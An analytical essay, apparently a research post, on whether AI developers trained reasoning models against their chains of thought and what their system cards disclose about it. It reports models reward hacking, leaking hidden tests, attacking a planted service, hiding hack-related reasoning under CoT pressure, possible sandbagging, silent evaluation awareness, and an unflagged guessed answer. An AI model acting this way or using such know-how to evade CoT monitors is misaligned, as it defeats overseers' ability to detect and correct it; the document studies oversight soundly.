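In the second stage, RL, the model responds to requests and a judge with access to the rules scores the responses. This time OpenAI withholds the CoT from the judge to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning, so the judge's reward is R(output). In this stage, OpenAI was already following something like its March 2025 advice three months before publishing it.

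Critics see deliberative alignment as the hard case because its two stages may differ in whether they put direct pressure on the CoT. During RL, the judge's reward puts no direct pressure on it. During fine-tuning, the model imitates reasoning that a judge has read and approved, which is direct pressure if one counts selection by CoT. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI denies "any direct optimization pressure" but also says it used deliberative alignment. Evidently, OpenAI either doesn't count such selection as direct pressure or used a different version of the method for gpt-oss, but the card doesn't specify which.

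This training could make it harder for monitors to tell whether a model is sincerely applying the rules or just reciting them. The model studies many examples in which reasoning about a dangerous request cites the rules and reaches the approved conclusion, so it might write much the same passage when it refuses for some other reason or intends to comply in a roundabout way. The risk grows if staff keep revising the examples whenever they see something alarming in the trained model's CoT, because repeated selection of this kind starts to work like a penalty on alarming reasoning.

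In OpenAI's favour, the fine-tuning examples teach the model to think about something, whereas the 2025 experiment punished a model for writing something down. The later RL stage also rewards only the answer, so it gives the model no direct reason to make its CoT look good. Some critics also accept that "optimization pressure" poorly describes choosing examples for a model to start from. These points seem a fair defence of the method, but less so of the wording. A developer that uses deliberative alignment could say in one sentence that no grader saw the CoT during RL but that a judge did see it when selecting fine-tuning examples.

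### From advice to commitment

OpenAI made its broadest policy statement in March 2026, at the end of a post on a different subject. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* refers to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models. This statement describes OpenAI's own conduct and drops the earlier qualifier "strong", although elsewhere OpenAI has described its policy as avoiding strong direct pressure.

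This commitment covers smaller models only if OpenAI counts them as frontier models, a term the post doesn't define. The post also doesn't make clear whether fine-tuning on selected reasoning applies pressure "directly". And a commitment doesn't show how a finished model was trained. A company can commit to keeping CoTs away from its graders and still fail to do so, and OpenAI found in 2026 that it had graded some by accident.

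In the same post, OpenAI promised that its system cards would report controllability alongside monitorability, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores are useful, but they describe the trained model and don't directly show how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem, noting that a model with low controllability could still lose monitorability through direct pressure on its CoT.

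OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable. The training section explains that the models learn through RL to refine their thinking, in nearly the same words that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. The sections on the CoT contain pages of results. Sol was about as monitorable as GPT-5.5 on average, but it followed instructions about its reasoning slightly more often, succeeding with 1.3% of CoTs of around 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that it was investigating the cause. Pressure on the CoT would be an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI doesn't say in the training section or the CoT sections whether any grader had seen a CoT.

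METR (2026) had made a more direct statement two weeks earlier in its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where it listed "refraining from training against the chain of thought" among the OpenAI practices it found reassuring. Taken literally, this is broader than the GPT-5 assurance because it doesn't mention hiding or obfuscation.

METR argued that Sol misbehaved openly. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, in one case by including code in its submissions that would reveal a hidden set of tests. METR reasoned that because this behaviour was so easy to detect, more dangerous tendencies would probably have been detected too. It partly credited OpenAI's restraint about the CoT for this.

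METR's endorsement supports OpenAI's account only to the extent that METR could check it. METR had access to Sol's raw CoT and to OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Reading the CoT can reveal some signs of pressure, but confirming what the graders received would require inspecting OpenAI's training systems, which METR doesn't report having done. METR said that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish that a model isn't learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

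METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's endorsement is best read as an informed outsider's acceptance of what OpenAI told it.

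### The wording for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI addressed the question in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, in a passage on why the model had become so much better at controlling its CoT. It wrote that it was "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". It had a reason to say so this time, because the improvement was large and, unlike in earlier models, the ability grew especially during RL. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions for controlling its CoT in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

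Although OpenAI decides what its graders receive, it probably wrote "fairly confident" because a frontier training run uses a very large number of graders, and because it had already learned that some of them could receive a CoT by accident. The hedge is probably more honest than a flat denial would have been. The word "significant" is more of a problem, because the card gives no figure for how much grading would count as significant or for how many episodes OpenAI checked.

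The table below lists three of OpenAI's statements and five things a developer might do. Each cell shows whether OpenAI could do that thing and still make that statement truthfully.

| Practice | No "direct optimization pressure on the CoT" (gpt-oss) | No direct pressure "to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning" (GPT-5) | No "significant direct CoT grading pressures" (Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
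| A grader penalises cheating that it finds in the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A grader penalises a plan to cheat stated in the CoT | No | Disputable | Only if the effect is small |
| A grader rewards shorter CoTs | No | Yes | Only if the effect is small |
| A judge selects fine-tuning examples whose CoTs apply the safety rules | Disputable | Yes | Disputable |
| A bug shows CoTs to a few graders | Only if the scores stay the same | Yes | Only if the effect is small |

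The first two practices in the table are easy to confuse in Astra's case. OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and it attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in grading during RL. It also says that it monitors training runs, including the CoTs. If the grader uses the CoT to distinguish deliberate cheating from honest mistakes, it is the kind of grader OpenAI advised against in 2025. The sentence about grading pressures implies that the grader judges only the model's actions, but OpenAI doesn't describe how the grader works.

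The card is similarly brief about fine-tuning. OpenAI says it teaches the model "how to think through concrete challenges", such as recognising an attempt to hijack it with hidden instructions or responding to signs of a mental health crisis. This could mean deliberative alignment or something close to it. OpenAI doesn't say here whether it selects the examples by their reasoning.

These omissions matter more for Astra than they would have for Sol. In June, METR warned that it might become more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the CoT, and Astra's CoT is a poorer guide to its conduct than Sol's was. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be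 due to Astra's CoT revealing less of its misbehaviour.

Tests based on the model's actions suggest that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI planted a vulnerable service next to very difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack it as a shortcut. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts at maximum effort, and Astra never did. A grader can detect such an attack without reading the CoT. However, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and in the coding simulation Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's did.

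OpenAI last amended the Astra card on September 29, 2026. By then it had added an appendix on two other models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The sentence about grading is in the part of the card about Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, says that monitorability fell and that preserving it is "a core goal of the research program", but not whether graders saw the CoT.

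The commitment may be changing. OpenAI now says that it remains committed to monitorability but that this "need not be via CoT monitoring", and names other methods, such as reading a model's internal activations or training it to confess. It says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also looking into training that would encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation. If that training rewards informative CoTs, as Anwar and Bakker's method does, OpenAI will have to drop or rewrite its promise not to apply optimization pressure directly to CoTs.

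## What has Anthropic said?

Anthropic first answered the question for its current models in October 2025, seven months after OpenAI published its recommendation. It has since given more detail, but has moved much of its safety argument from system cards to separate risk reports. Readers may now need both documents to find out how Anthropic trained a single model.

### The first answer

In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a section on reasoning faithfulness, which is how well a model's reasoning reflects its actual motives and later actions. Anthropic wrote that reading the CoT had been routinely useful in its safety work, and that it expected Sonnet 4.5's CoT to be faithful enough to remain useful. It had no good test of faithfulness, because its older tests relied on subtle misbehavior that newer models had mostly stopped showing. Instead, staff reviewed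 a significant part of the data from late in training and found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model then did.

That section does not mention whether training rewarded or penalised anything in the reasoning. The omission matters because a review of the reasoning reveals little if training has taught the model to keep that reasoning looking harmless. Anthropic revised the card on October 10, but the only change it listed was to an author's name in a footnote.

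Anthropic answered later that month, in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote that parts of the RL set-up for earlier models "could in principle have directly penalized" some kinds of unwanted content in the reasoning, but that this was not true of Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. Few people reading about Sonnet 4.5 would look for this in another model's card.

The statement covers only penalties. The Haiku card does not rule out a reward for reasoning that looks careful or safe, which could have much the same effect as a penalty on reasoning that doesn't. The statement also doesn't address the length of reasoning, although Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 in a way that affected how long it reasons. The model learned to track how much of its context window (the text it can work with at once) it had used, so that it would wrap up its answer near the limit and keep reasoning when it had room. Anthropic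 doesn't explain what reward taught it this. A reward for finishing tasks within the limit might have been enough, and would still be R(output), while a reward that counted reasoning tokens would not.

Anthropic also made an exception for supervised learning. Earlier in training, both new models learned from data that included reasoning written by prior models. If those prior models were the ones whose training could have penalised unwanted content, the new models may have inherited some of the effect. In its summary of the same chapter, Anthropic writes that "nothing about its training process should actively compromise faithfulness", which is a little too confident given the exception.

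### The correction to the Opus 4.5 card

When Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, it did not disclose whether it had trained on the model's chain of thought. It added a paragraph about this on December 5, in a batch of changes that mostly fixed typos and captions. In it, Anthropic says that no reward or penalty in the model's reinforcement learning depended on "the content of the model's reasoning text". It says the same of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which broadens its earlier statement about those two models to cover rewards.

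The paragraph repeats the exception for supervised data containing earlier models' reasoning, so it is more accurate than Anthropic's own one-line description of the change as not training on the chain of thought at all. The word "content" does not rule out a reward based on length. Opus 4.5 came with a new "effort" setting that lets users choose how many tokens the model uses, including for reasoning. Anthropic introduces the setting without explaining how it trained the model to respond to it.

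Anthropic put the paragraph at the end of a section about hidden messages. In theory, a model could hide information in how it writes its reasoning, for instance by using a bulleted list to mean one thing and a numbered list another. To check, Anthropic took 11,000 mathematics transcripts from RL and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, paraphrase the reasoning, which would have erased most of any such code. It then fine-tuned one copy of the Opus 4.5 base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The two copies scored about the same on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so whatever the paraphrasing removed was not helping much.

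The paraphrasing experiment is good evidence that Opus 4.5 does its mathematics in ordinary language. It provides little evidence about whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning, because if the reasoning omits a plan to cheat, the paraphrase will too. The statement about rewards is more relevant to that question, because it rules out one of the more obvious reasons for a model to learn to leave things out.

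Elsewhere in the card, however, Anthropic describes training meant to influence how the model reasons. It gave Opus 4.5 requests from users whose problems had a convenient but unethical solution, so that the model would learn to think these cases through and respond well. Anthropic suspects this kind of training also made the model more likely to consider whether a prompt was a test. Both statements can be true if the model learned this reasoning by imitation, or if graders scored only its responses, but Anthropic doesn't specify. OpenAI's deliberative alignment presents a similar problem.

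Anthropic's handling of these remarks about tests supports its account. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in an evaluation, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic removed the kinds of training data and environments that it suspected of causing the problem. It says that it did not try to discourage evaluation awareness directly, although penalising the remarks would have been an easy way to get rid of them. The remarks were about as common in Opus 4.5 as in Sonnet 4.5, and they would probably have been less common if Anthropic had penalised them.

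### From system cards to risk reports

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to do serious damage by pursuing goals of its own. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, separately from the system card. It later decided that risk reports would cover all its models and safeguards together, and that each system card would explain how a new model changes the overall assessment.

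The answer about training became more qualified in the risk report of April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to a limited set of partners because of its capabilities. That report contains the two exceptions described earlier, for filtered fine-tuning data and for the technical error that exposed reasoning to reward code. (Accidents of this kind also affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.)

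In 2025, Anthropic described what the rewards in a particular training run had depended on. In the April report, it instead said that it does not train against monitoring, which sounds more like a policy about the purpose of training. If someone rewarded tidy reasoning without thinking about monitors, that would contradict the 2025 wording but perhaps not the April wording. The report also mentions what Anthropic "generally" does not reward, but this only partly rules out such a reward. The April statement still deserves more trust than December's unqualified denial, because its exceptions suggest that staff had checked.

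Claude Sonnet 5 followed on June 30, 2026. In its card, Anthropic describes the training only in general terms, and neither that description nor the update on alignment risk mentions what the rewards depended on. The update refers readers to the Mythos Preview report, saying that Anthropic's background expectations are largely unchanged and that it monitored Sonnet 5's training in a similar way. Readers can't tell from this whether any grader received Sonnet 5's reasoning, though it could mean that the April statement still applies, including its exceptions.

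The card contains some indirect evidence. Anthropic reviewed tens of thousands of transcripts from Sonnet 5's training and found a large increase in "glitchy" passages in the reasoning, such as a stray Chinese character in the middle of an English sentence. Characters from non-Latin scripts became more common as training went on, then became rarer in the answers but not in the reasoning. If graders had penalised stray characters in both places, one would expect a decline in both. The pattern fits training that scored only the answers, at least for language. It also suggests that training the answers to avoid stray characters did little to remove them from the reasoning.

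Sonnet 5's reasoning also included unflattering admissions. One user asked for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only a dollar figure. The model had no way to look up the price, so it tried out several totals in its CoT, called its estimate "pure speculation", and then answered $8,400.00 without a caveat. On another task, it chose 300 as the "SAFEST bet" because that seemed to be the answer the task's author intended, although its own reasoning supported a different answer. A grader that penalised bad thoughts would probably have made such admissions rarer, so they are weak evidence that no such grader was used in training. The evidence is weak because a grader given the CoT in only a small share of episodes might have left most of these admissions in place.

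Later cards continue to build on earlier assessments. In July, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5 compared with an existing model. In September, the cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5 relied on a company-wide risk report from August. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, discusses the card's alignment risk section under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a single statement about training would cover both.

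This arrangement avoids repetition and works well for a statement of policy, but less well for facts about a single training run. A bug might pass the CoT to some graders while one model is trained but not the next, even if the company's policy and monitoring stay the same. Launch announcements don't fill this gap, since they mostly describe how a model behaves. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches or improves on Sonnet 5 on most measures of alignment.

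### How much of the safety argument rests on the reasoning?

In the Haiku 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe faithfulness was "load-bearing for safety" at the time. It considered faithful reasoning helpful but not crucial in the short term, and thought it might matter more once models could act with extreme subtlety. If that is right, a mistake about how Haiku 4.5 was trained would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion that the model was safe to release.

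But Anthropic used the reasoning in several places in the same assessment. In its automated audits, for example, 9% of Haiku 4.5's transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, so Anthropic trusted its results somewhat less. It could make that adjustment only because the suspicion appeared in the text. Anthropic had not examined Haiku 4.5's internal activations, which might have revealed suspicions that did not appear there.

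SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage, shows more directly how the CoT can help a monitor detect sabotage. In one scenario, the model has to pay a user's debts to friends while secretly sending extra money to someone else, and a monitor looks for anything suspicious. Haiku 4.5 was much worse at doing this undetected when it reasoned first, because the monitor could read its reasoning, which generally revealed the plan.

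Anthropic relied more on the reasoning in its case for Opus 4.5. To check whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts. Researchers who checked the flagged cases found mostly grading errors, apart from one biology test with many refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that this review would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned. It thought such behaviour unlikely because it believed current models would not sandbag consistently "without sometimes verbalizing their intentions".

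That argument depends on the CoT, and the results of the capability tests depend on that argument. Anthropic had some other evidence that the model was not holding back. When it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and of refusing, scores on a set of biology questions did not change significantly. One might expect them to rise if the model had been holding back. Anthropic called this investigation preliminary.

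In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic made only the weaker claim that a topic missing from the CoT is probably not the subject of sophisticated reasoning. That claim still matters to the safety argument, because a long and careful plan to deceive Anthropic would presumably require sophisticated reasoning. If the claim helps support the conclusion, it is no longer accurate to call the CoT merely helpful.

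Evidence from later models gives some reason to doubt the claim. In May 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning with the model's internal activations. In a small but not negligible share of RL episodes, the activations suggested that the model was considering how a grader would judge it, although the text never mentioned this. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also did not always put into words its awareness of being tested or its reasoning about being graded. Its reasoning was also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models' reasoning.

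These findings don't refute the April claim. Noticing a grader may take very little computation, so a model could do it silently and still have to write down a complicated plan. But the findings do show that a topic's absence from the CoT is poor evidence that the model hasn't thought of it. They also show that Anthropic can look for such thoughts by reading the model's activations, which makes it less dependent on the CoT to the extent that this method works.

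The CoT also matters more when the model is more capable. Anthropic could point out that Sonnet 5 almost never managed to carry out a harmful task unnoticed in sabotage tests. A safety argument based on that inability can hold even if the CoT is rather uninformative. As models improve, the argument has to rely more on their good intentions or on monitoring, and the CoT is relevant to both. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from very low in the Sonnet 5 card to low in the September cards.

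### What does it mean when a card gives no answer?

Anthropic twice failed to disclose whether it had rewarded or penalized a model's reasoning when, by its own later account, it had a good answer. The Sonnet 4.5 card did not mention rewards on the reasoning, and the Haiku 4.5 card then reported that there had been no penalties. The Opus 4.5 card lacked the answer for eleven days. This seems most likely to have been an oversight, since Anthropic had answered the same question a month earlier and added the missing paragraph along with some typo corrections.

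These two cases show that an omission doesn't prove a developer has something to hide, but they are a biased sample. Developers have more reason to correct an omission when the answer is good than when it is embarrassing, so the omissions they correct will tend to look innocent.

Anthropic has also given some general reasons for leaving things out. Before it published the Sonnet 5 card, it asked an instance of Mythos Preview with access to many internal Slack channels to check whether a draft of the alignment section misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. In the prompt, Anthropic said it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not stand behind.

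Two of those reasons could apply to a statement about graders. Anthropic might regard the details of its rewards as a trade secret, or its staff might not be sure enough that no grader had received the CoT. The second became more plausible after the technical error came to light, because a careful company that has had to qualify one denial may hesitate to issue another. The reviewing model found no material misrepresentations in the draft, though it noted a few findings that the prose understated. This review is a limited safeguard because the reviewer was Anthropic's own model and compared the draft with internal discussions, so it could easily miss a problem with the graders that nobody had discussed.

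How much a reader can infer from an omission depends on how often a developer with a good answer would give it. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that no reward depended on the CoT. Suppose also that a developer would never mention the matter if some reward did. The table shows how confident the reader should be after finding no statement.

| Chance that a developer with a good answer publishes it | Confidence after finding no statement |
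|---|---|
| 20% | 76% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 95% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a missing statement meant little in September 2025, when Anthropic had no habit of making one. An omission became more informative after Anthropic had given the same assurance for three models in a row. It became less informative with the move to risk reports, since Anthropic may now leave the matter out of a card only because it covers it elsewhere. Anthropic may also tell outside evaluators things that it doesn't publish. METR, for example, has had access to unpublished evidence. If every card included a fixed line on the subject, as Greenblatt has called for, a missing answer would again be a serious warning, as in the bottom row of the table.

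## What have the other developers said?

By autumn 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI, like Anthropic, had not said whether they trained their current models against the CoT. Google has since published a good deal about its models' CoTs, including an experiment on how training pressure affects them. The most detailed answers come from companies, most of them Chinese, that release their models' weights with papers describing the training.

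OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss is a denial, while Anthropic has admitted exposing reasoning to reward code. Other developers publish a training recipe detailed enough for readers to work out whether they trained on chains of thought, and some have said nothing. The same developer may give different kinds of answers for different models, or even for different training stages of one model.

A finding that a developer has said nothing can be wrong if the search missed something, and it can go out of date whenever the developer publishes a new card or amends an old one, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5. It also doesn't show that the developer refused to answer, because the developer may never have been asked.

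### Google DeepMind

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assesses the model under the company's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), a policy on severe risks. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the assessment included an analysis of the CoT's legibility, or how easily a person can follow it.

Legibility matters for monitoring but reveals little about training. Two models could get the same legibility score for different reasons. One might reason in clear English because it learned from human text and later training didn't change the habit, and the other because a grader penalized unclear reasoning during training.

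Shah and Farquhar were writing for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which wants to keep CoTs transparent for as long as possible. They think the team's work helped create a tentative industry consensus that the CoT is worth preserving. Shah and a colleague, Anca Dragan, have also called for more scrutiny of training practices that could make CoTs opaque. But Shah and Farquhar also mention a framework for working out when a developer can optimise the CoT without much threat to its legibility. Google's safety researchers evidently don't rule out all such training, whereas OpenAI has promised not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the CoT. The framework doesn't show whether Google has ever optimised Gemini's CoT in this way.

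Their summary also suggests that a good answer from Google would have to cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team has published an analysis titled "SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties". If SFT has that much influence, a statement about RL graders alone would leave out the stage that matters most for Gemini's safety. Google would also need to say whether it selected the fine-tuning examples by the content of their CoTs.

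Google published much more about CoTs in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Davies and Bearman (2026) compared Google's disclosures with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They recommend measuring legibility by having a model rate each CoT from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and found that Google does much the same. Google also compares monitors that read only a model's actions, only its CoT, or both. Its safety reports do not systematically cover faithfulness, though its researchers have studied it elsewhere.

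Google found Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but described Argon's chain of thought as still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

All of this describes the finished model. Davies and Bearman considered 21 possible disclosures and chose five priorities, none of which is a measure of training pressure. They reasoned that outsiders often can't verify such measures and that developers are unlikely to reveal details of their training. A developer could therefore earn full marks in their audit without disclosing whether a grader ever saw the CoT. (Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, earned full marks on one indicator, how much the CoT helps a monitor, and partial marks on the other four.)

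Google also assessed how well Argon can control its CoT and concluded that, after adjusting for CoT length, Argon was no better than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its CoT, stronger than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. Cheng adds that Gemini models in general, even weaker ones, are better at controlling their CoTs than OpenAI's models.

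Direct pressure on the CoT might produce that kind of control, but so might ordinary RL or data from other models, as Wang and colleagues found at OpenAI. The Gemini scores are a good reason to ask Google about its training, but they don't show whether Google put direct pressure on the CoT.

### Google's experiment on training pressure

The part of the Argon report closest to this question is an experiment that Cheng quotes. To estimate the effect of training on the CoT, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

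If the number of hacks grew in line with the suspicious features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by how often the model used words about hacking would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was probably hacking more.

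In a similar run with the model's thoughts hidden, Google found that the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the thoughts caused the change, since RL alone did not produce it. It also gives Baker and colleagues' 2025 result at OpenAI some support from a second company. However, the two runs were small, and the model under pressure still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so a CoT monitor would have lost much of its value but not all of it.

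The comparison implies that in at least one of Google's training set-ups, whatever determined the reward could once see the model's thoughts, and that Google later stopped this. The run was outside production, so Google is neither confirming nor denying that Gemini 4 Argon was trained this way. The obvious question for Google is whether any production model was trained in a similar set-up before the change.

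Access to CoTs would only partly help outsiders answer that question. Google says it may give third parties raw CoTs when this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective, but as with METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, this access would not confirm what the graders received.

### xAI, Meta, Amazon and Mistral

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August 2025, deals with risks from malicious use and from loss of control. xAI sorts the behaviours it measures into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. These are again properties of a finished model.

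The finding that xAI was silent on the subject is based on what the company had published by autumn 2025. It doesn't show that xAI refused to answer, and it doesn't cover the models xAI has released since.

What Meta and Amazon have disclosed is even less certain. The 2025 finding did not cover either company, and Davies and Bearman audited only the three developers they considered the leaders, so there is no dated finding to cite that either company has been silent. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that published a brief on CoT monitorability in January 2026. But a company can value monitorability and still reward its models for tidy reasoning, either by accident or because it thinks the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Meta, like Google, also took part in a METR review in which developers shared raw CoTs, but sharing CoTs is not the same as disclosing how it trained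 the models that wrote them.

Mistral published a training recipe for its Magistral reasoning models in June 2025. During RL, it gave a small bonus when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language, and it penalised attempts that came close to the maximum length. The CoT could therefore affect the reward only through its language and length. A CoT containing a plan to cheat would have earned the same bonus as an honest one in the same language. The recipe may not apply to Mistral's later models.

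### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, two months before OpenAI advised against strong pressure on the chain of thought (CoT). DeepSeek had little reason at the time to think its methods would look bad, so its account is probably candid. The account describes four stages of training, and the CoT mattered in all of them.

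Before applying any RL to the model, DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on long examples of reasoning. Many of these came from R1-Zero, an earlier model that had learned to reason through RL alone and whose CoTs were often hard to read. DeepSeek processed these examples and filtered them for readable CoTs.

In the second stage, RL on reasoning problems, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency to the reward for a correct answer. The language reward was the share of words in the CoT that were in the intended language. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct attempt at an English problem scores 2.0 if its CoT is entirely in English and 1.8 if a fifth of the words are in Chinese. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but kept it because people preferred the result.

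The language reward is plainly R(output, CoT), but it gives a model no incentive to hide anything. It may even help a monitor, which can work better with one language than with a mixture. A subtler risk is that a model that reasons more effectively in a mixture of languages has to write its reasoning differently than it otherwise would, and nobody has established how closely the two versions correspond.

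DeepSeek then had the model make many attempts at each problem and kept the good ones for another round of fine-tuning. It discarded CoTs that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters mostly concern appearance, but the one on code might remove information useful to a monitor, because a draft of a program in the CoT can reveal a trick that isn't described in the surrounding prose. DeepSeek also used a language model to judge some of the outputs, but doesn't make clear whether the judge was given the CoTs.

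It is also unclear which model this fine-tuning started from. DeepSeek refers to DeepSeek-V3-Base, its pretrained model, which suggests DeepSeek went back to that model. If so, the earlier language reward affected R1 only indirectly, through the examples.

The last stage was RL on a broader range of tasks. DeepSeek used rules to check responses to reasoning problems for accuracy and format, and reward models to score responses to general requests. The helpfulness reward model scored only the answer, while the harmlessness reward model scored both the answer and the CoT.

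Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour. In one attempt, the model refuses after a sentence of reasoning. In another, it drafts the letter in its CoT, decides against it, and refuses in exactly the same words. A grader that evaluates only the answers has to give both attempts the same score, but DeepSeek's harmlessness grader, which also evaluates the CoT, could give the second a lower one. Training on these scores might stop the model from considering how to write such letters, or the model might still consider it and leave the draft out of its CoT.

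This grader is the closest thing in DeepSeek's disclosures to what OpenAI later warned against. It looked for harmful content rather than the plans to cheat that OpenAI's experiment penalised, but such a grader could easily classify a plan to deceive a user as harmful too.

DeepSeek had an understandable reason to include the CoT. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw reasoning, so harmful text in the CoT reaches users almost as directly as harmful text in the answer. OpenAI faced the same problem with gpt-oss seven months later and chose not to include the CoT.

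It is still unclear how much the harmlessness grader changed R1's reasoning. Researchers can download the model and count how often it states bad intentions, but to measure the grader's effect, they would need to compare it with a version of R1 trained the same way without that grader. Producing that version would require repeating the last stage of training.

### MiniMax's reward model

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, began RL for its June 2025 model M1 with reasoning tasks, which it rewarded for correctness and format. It then gradually mixed in general tasks scored by reward models. Those scores covered the CoT, and the reward models favoured long CoTs, so M1 learned to write longer ones to score higher. MiniMax repeatedly detected this and recalibrated the reward model, but found the bias hard to remove.

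This counts as an admission, though MiniMax presents it as an engineering problem. It is also a good example of unintended pressure. MiniMax did not want longer reasoning for its own sake, but once a reward model could take the CoT into account, all of that model's quirks affected the reward.

The extra length wouldn't necessarily help a monitor, because a model can write reasoning that earns a grader's reward without using that reasoning. Anwar and Bakker rewarded a control model only for writing more, and it remained hard to monitor.

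### Recipes with a step missing

Other open-weight developers described their training in some detail but didn't say whether the reward models could see the CoT, which is the most important fact here. The table covers six recipes from 2025. "Unclear" means that the developer's account doesn't give enough information to tell.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples selected by their CoT? | Rule-based reward for format, language or length? | Reward model saw the CoT? |
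|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January) | Yes, for readability | Format and language | Yes, for harmlessness |
| Qwen3 (May) | Yes, for readability and quality | Unclear | Unclear |
| Llama Nemotron (May) | Unclear | Format | Unclear |
| MiniMax-M1 (June) | Unclear | Format | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (July) | Unclear | Length | Unclear |
| GLM-4.5 (August) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Alibaba's Qwen team was fairly open about how it chose the first fine-tuning examples for Qwen3. It removed CoTs that were incomprehensible, that showed signs of guesswork, or whose reasoning didn't match the final answer. The last filter probably helps a monitor, because it favours examples in which the reasoning leads to the answer. The filter on guesswork is more worrying. It would remove text like Claude Sonnet 5's remark that its price for three water heaters was "pure speculation". A model trained on examples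 without such admissions might stop guessing, or it might learn to guess without admitting it.

The Qwen team said much less about RL. After training the model on reasoning problems, it fine-tuned the model to answer without a CoT when asked, then applied RL to about 20 kinds of task, partly to align the model with people's preferences. It did not say whether the graders for preferences saw only the answers. Some outside researchers assume that they also saw the CoTs, because the weights are public and Chinese developers have to follow strict rules on content. That gives the company a motive to grade the CoTs, but a developer can publish weights without doing so, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

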